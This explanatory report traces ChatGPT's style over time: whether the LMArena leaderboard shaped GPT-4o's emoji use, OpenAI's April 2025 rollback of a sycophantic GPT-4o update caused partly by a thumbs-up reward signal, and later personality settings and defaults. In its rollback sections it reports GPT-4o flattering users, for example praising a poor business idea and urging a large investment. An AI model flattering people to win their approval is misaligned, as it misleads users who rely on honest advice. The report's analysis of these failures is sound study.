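For most of this period, the main ranking did not correct for style. In November 2024 LMArena announced GPT-4o's overall rank and its style-controlled rank separately, and it still compared the two in its April 2025 work on tone. Style control was evidently the default for ordinary chat by 26 August 2025, because Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records an exception that day for the search leaderboard, where LMArena had noticed that style affected votes differently. The changelog starts on 14 July 2025 and has no entry for the switch, so it probably happened between April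 and mid-July.

The leaderboard therefore still rewarded length and formatting when OpenAI released its January and March updates. A developer that wanted a higher rank had a reason to make answers longer and, to a much smaller extent, to add lists and bold text.

Style control is still the default for text in 2026, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a third-party record of the 28 October ranking. Arena now uses the same technique to correct for other biases. In May 2026 it added one term for voters' tendency to favour the answer on the left and another for the advantage a model has when earlier answers in the conversation came from the same company's models. The standard adjustment does not seem to have included emoji, at least at first. The style control data that LMArena supplied with its release of 140,000 conversations in July 2025 consisted of token and markdown counts.

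### Whether the leaderboard shaped GPT-4o

OpenAI could have used the leaderboard to choose between versions of GPT-4o. Neowin's *OpenAI releases updated GPT-4o model that reclaims the No.1 spot* reported that OpenAI entered the November 2024 version as "anonymous-chatbot" in the week before its release and collected more than 8,000 votes. Arena's rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 2026), let companies test several unreleased variants and receive the results privately, along with conversation data to help improve their models. A company could release whichever variant did best, and any stylistic habit that helped it win would reach users even if nobody had trained the model to have it.

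There is less evidence that OpenAI did this with the January version. The closest thing to a stated aim is a memo from about ten months later, which the *Wall Street Journal* obtained and Victor Tangermann described in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*. In it, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that "we should be at the top of things like LM arena". He also wanted to make "better use of user signals". The memo shows that OpenAI's leadership cared about the ranking in December 2025, but it doesn't show how the company had trained GPT-4o the winter before.

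GPT-4o's ranks are a better test, and they give little support to the idea that it needed emoji to compete. The November 2024 version was first both with and without style control, two months before OpenAI announced the increase in emoji. The January version, with more emoji, was fifth by late March. The March version, with fewer, took second place and scored 30 points higher than January's, according to Geekflare's *Is ChatGPT-4o Now the Best AI Model?*

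Fifth place in late March does not show how the January version ranked when it was new, because rivals had released models since then. The 30-point gap is more useful because both versions were on the same leaderboard at the same time. It corresponds to the March version winning about 54% of votes against the January one. But OpenAI said the March version was better at following detailed instructions and solving technical problems, and these improvements could have outweighed any votes lost by cutting emoji. So although the version with fewer emoji did better, the gap does not show that cutting emoji helped.

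The March version also kept its place after style control became the default. LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* still ranked it second in October 2025, with 1,440 points, 11 behind the leader, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its score stayed high after the adjustment for length and markdown, so those can't have been the main reason for it.

An indirect influence from the leaderboard is harder to rule out. Voters rewarded enthusiasm in early 2025, and a model tuned to sound enthusiastic might use more emoji as a side effect, even if the emoji won no votes. OpenAI could have got the same result from its own users' ratings without considering Chatbot Arena.

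## OpenAI's account of the April 2025 rollback and its later changes of style

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered people, and then published two explanations. It has otherwise said little about how its users' ratings shaped the model. The explanations concern sycophancy rather than formatting, but they describe how the company trained and tested GPT-4o in the months when users were complaining about emoji.

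### The rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. In its release note, OpenAI promised better use of memory, better problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" to make GPT-4o more proactive. Users found that the model praised almost anything. Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, quoted its reply to a user who proposed selling excrement on a stick as a gag gift. GPT-4o called the idea "genius", and the user reported that it also recommended investing $30,000. The quoted passage has no emoji or lists, so the model could flatter extravagantly without the formatting users had complained about since January.

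OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gives a timeline of the rollback. By Sunday 27 April the company had decided that the model was misbehaving. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April.

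Willison (2025) compared leaked copies of the two prompts in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. The old prompt told GPT-4o to "Try to match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking." The new one told it to be direct and "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". An OpenAI employee had written that the original system message had unintended effects. According to Willison, OpenAI later confirmed that the line about vibe had not caused them, though it had been an obvious suspect, and other observers reported that the line had been in the prompt for much longer. The new prompt was a stopgap while OpenAI replaced the model.

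The old line could still have affected emoji. An instruction to match how people speak would lead a model to use more emoji with someone who types them, as OpenAI said GPT-4o did in January. The line was in the prompt by late March, but it is unclear whether it was there in January. The line also wouldn't explain emoji in answers to people who never used any.

OpenAI wrote that it had returned to "the previous GPT‑4o version", without giving that version's date. This was very probably the 27 March version rather than the January one, which used more emoji. The release notes list no update to the model between 27 March and 25 April. In its May post, OpenAI also counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launch. The release notes list six updates, but the one from September 2024 was about uploaded files and memory. Leaving that one out gives five, so an unlisted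 major update in April would make the total too high.

### How the thumbs-up signal contributed

OpenAI concluded that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together caused the sycophancy. The changes were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believed the changes had collectively weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It did not say what the primary signal measured or how much weight each signal had.

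A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 1 point and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives the honest answer 0 and the flattering one 1. If thumbs count for 15% of the total, the honest answer scores 0.85 and the flattering one 0.66. If a second change then moves another 15% of the weight from the primary signal to one that gives the same scores as thumbs, the honest answer scores 0.70 and the flattering one 0.72. Either change alone would have left the honest answer ahead, so testing them separately would not have revealed the problem.

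Thumbs ratings also differ from the paired comparisons that developers use to train an ordinary reward model, because the user rates one answer, often straight after reading it and without seeing an alternative. Someone who asks whether to leave a job can tell at once that an answer is encouraging, but may need months to find out whether the advice was good. In its first explanation, OpenAI blamed this kind of short-term feedback and said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

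The two explanations seem inconsistent about whether training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback was new. The first describes teaching models with this feedback as a normal part of OpenAI's work, while the second says that the April update "introduced" the reward signal based on it. Willison (2025), in a commentary that shares the title of OpenAI's second post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that the company had apparently not used the ratings this way before, after collecting them for a couple of years. Both explanations could be true, since OpenAI may have used the ratings earlier to select training examples or compare versions, and only turned them into a score for reinforcement learning in April.

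### Why OpenAI launched it anyway

Before launching a new version, OpenAI ran safety tests, hands-on trials by experts on its staff, and offline evaluations on prepared sets of prompts. It then ran a small A/B test, giving the new version to some users and comparing their thumbs ratings, choices between side-by-side answers, and usage patterns with those of other users.

The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. No test before launch specifically tracked sycophancy. Some of the experts said the model "felt" slightly off, but sycophancy was not explicitly on their list of things to look for, and some were more concerned about its change in tone and style. OpenAI launched the model despite these concerns because users had responded well, and later described the decision as "the wrong call". Willison thought the biggest mistake was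 trusting the test results over the experts.

The A/B test was a particularly weak check on the new reward signal because it relied partly on the same ratings. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well in a test that counts them, even if its answers are no better.

### What this says about emoji

OpenAI does not mention emoji, bold text or lists in its explanations. The experts who disliked the tone and style might have had formatting in mind, but the company did not say what exactly they disliked. A reward signal introduced in April also can't have caused the increase in emoji that OpenAI announced in January.

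Users' preferences could still have affected the January version, either through other reward signals or through OpenAI's choice of which version to release. OpenAI wrote that each major update involved new post-training (supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning) and that it regularly ran A/B tests before launch.

OpenAI cited users' preferences to justify its August 2024 update. It said at the time that it was constantly adding good training data, removing bad data and trying new methods, guided partly by user feedback. OpenAI plausibly used the same process for the January version, but it has not published the results of any test of that version.

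It isn't clear that a thumbs signal would favour emoji. Both flattery and emoji can please people at first, but users may miss flattery more easily than emoji. Those who were tired of emoji could press thumbs-down, as at least one forum user reported doing. The overall effect would depend on which users rated answers, and OpenAI has published nothing about that.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

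In its first explanation, OpenAI said that one default personality could not suit 500 million weekly users and promised a choice of several. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, offered that choice. Fortune (2025) described a sarcastic "cynic" and an "efficient and blunt" robot.

OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, but restored it after paying subscribers said they preferred its "conversational style and warmth", according to SlashGear's *4 Big Changes Coming To ChatGPT In 2026*. Tech Digest reported that OpenAI also made GPT-5 warmer after users complained that it felt cold. GPT-5.1 followed in November 2025, within seven months of OpenAI withdrawing a version of GPT-4o that was too eager to please. MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches Smarter, More Conversational ChatGPT 5.1* (2025) described the new model as "warmer and more empathetic than before".

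The reaction to losing GPT-4o in August shows that many people cared about the model's personality, but it is poor evidence that they liked the formatting or wanted more emoji. The version they lost was probably still close to the March one, since OpenAI's release notes list no later change to its writing style, so these users had grown used to fewer emoji than in January. An answer can also be warm without emoji, by acknowledging a worry or remembering what someone said earlier.

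OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but kept it available to software developers. According to SlashGear, OpenAI said that 0.1% of users were using the model by then. If that means weekly users, it is between 500,000 and a million people, based on the 500 million that OpenAI reported in April 2025 and the billion it reported in August 2026. The share probably understates how many people liked GPT-4o, because newer models were the default and users had to select the old one.

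### Written guidance and settings

In September 2025 OpenAI expanded its guidance on default personality in the Model Spec, the document in which it publishes how its models should behave. It added the new principles and examples to an existing section called "Use appropriate style". When OpenAI introduced an earlier version of the document, it had already described default guidance on formatting, with "neat bullet points" as one example, and a warm, empathetic default style. The Model Spec also explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but the April update was sycophantic anyway. OpenAI acknowledged afterwards that "stating our goals isn't enough on its own" and that it needed strong tests as well.

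New settings gave users more direct control over ChatGPT's style. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for 12 November 2025 announced new presets, including Friendly, Efficient and Professional, and said that GPT-5.1 followed custom instructions more reliably. Users had complained in early 2025 that these instructions soon stopped working. On 19 December OpenAI added separate controls for warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emoji.

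Users can set each control to more, less or default. Mashable's *ChatGPT update lets users customize a warmer and more enthusiastic bot* pointed out that users still could not exclude emoji entirely. OpenAI's announcement also did not mention a control for bold text, one of the hardest habits for users to suppress. But warmth and emoji had separate controls, so someone who missed GPT-4o's manner could ask for a warm tone with few emoji.

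In March 2026 OpenAI dropped the Nerdy personality preset, whose reward signal had encouraged goblin metaphors. The company said it wanted to simplify the options and improve the quality of answers.

### Changes to the default in 2026

OpenAI kept adjusting the default after it introduced the settings. The table lists the 2026 changes that most directly concerned how ChatGPT's answers read or looked. Most entries come from OpenAI's notes and announcements, and the June entry comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Instant now better understands what users actually want*.

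| Date | Model | Change that OpenAI described |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured tone, with the most important information first |
| 3 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer unnecessary caveats and overly declarative phrases |
| 16 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…" |
| 5 May | GPT-5.5 Instant | Less "overformatting" and fewer "gratuitous emojis" |
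| 28 May | GPT-5.5 Instant | Fewer overly long or bullet-heavy answers |
| June | GPT-5.5 Instant | Answers that feel "less templated" |
| 6 August | GPT-5.6 Sol | Tighter formatting and less unneeded detail |
| 7 October | GPT-6 | Text combined with visuals and interactive elements |

OpenAI came closest to conceding the complaints of early 2025 in its May announcement, which concerned a much later model. *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) said that gratuitous emoji could make answers "feel cluttered", and promised to remove clutter while keeping ChatGPT's warmth. In one of its examples, the older GPT-5.3 Instant checks some algebra and puts a pointing-hand emoji before its closing advice, while the newer model's answer has no emoji.

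The lists were harder to remove. In another example, the user asks for a new place to drink tea. GPT-5.3 Instant lists seven, and GPT-5.5 Instant lists four, each under its own introductory line. OpenAI chose this example to show off the new model, yet the answer was still heavily structured, and three weeks later the company announced a further reduction in bullet points. Tom's Guide's *I tested GPT-5.5 Instant* did report an improvement, calling the model "less eager to impress you with volume".

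By August, OpenAI was using GPT-5.5 Instant as an example of too much formatting. *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) compares how GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.6 Sol answer a question about whether a cyclist will get wet on the way to the beach, and then a follow-up about leaving at 5:30. GPT-5.5 Instant uses nine bullet points across its two answers, while GPT-5.6 Sol uses none and replies in short paragraphs with a weather graphic. OpenAI picked these examples, so they show the style it was aiming for but don't show how often the models wrote this way.

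In the same announcement, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol would correct users when simply agreeing would not help them. More than a year after the rollback, the company was still working on excessive agreement as well as formatting. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reported that some users found the flattery as bad as ever, but the reviewer's own five tests suggested otherwise.

OpenAI made answers more visual even as their text became plainer. In January 2026, it began adding small graphics to everyday answers and highlighting names that users could tap for more information. In October, GPT-6 added diagrams, side-by-side comparisons, calculators and games inside the conversation. Wheatley (2026) described the new look in the headline *With GPT-6, ChatGPT's responses are much more visually appealing and interactive*. OpenAI said that ChatGPT could choose the format automatically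 and still give a simple text answer where that worked best. Its release notes for the rest of October announce no further change to the style of written answers.

### Whether settings solve the problem

Settings are a sensible response to differences in taste, since any single default will annoy someone. A control lets people who like emoji and people who don't both get what they want, and OpenAI doesn't have to decide which group's ratings matter more.

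ChatGPT's personality settings help less when the same person wants different formats in different conversations. Someone may want numbered steps in a recipe but unbroken prose in a short story. The settings apply to all of a user's chats, so asking for fewer lists could make the recipe harder to follow. Many of the complaints in early 2025 were only about bullet points in fiction or philosophy. A model that chose the right format for each request would help these users more than a setting would.

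The default also affects everyone who never opens the settings. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) observed that even subtle changes to a chatbot's tone can provoke a backlash. OpenAI changed the default several times in the year after it added the controls, so it evidently did not think that letting people turn down the emoji and lists was enough.
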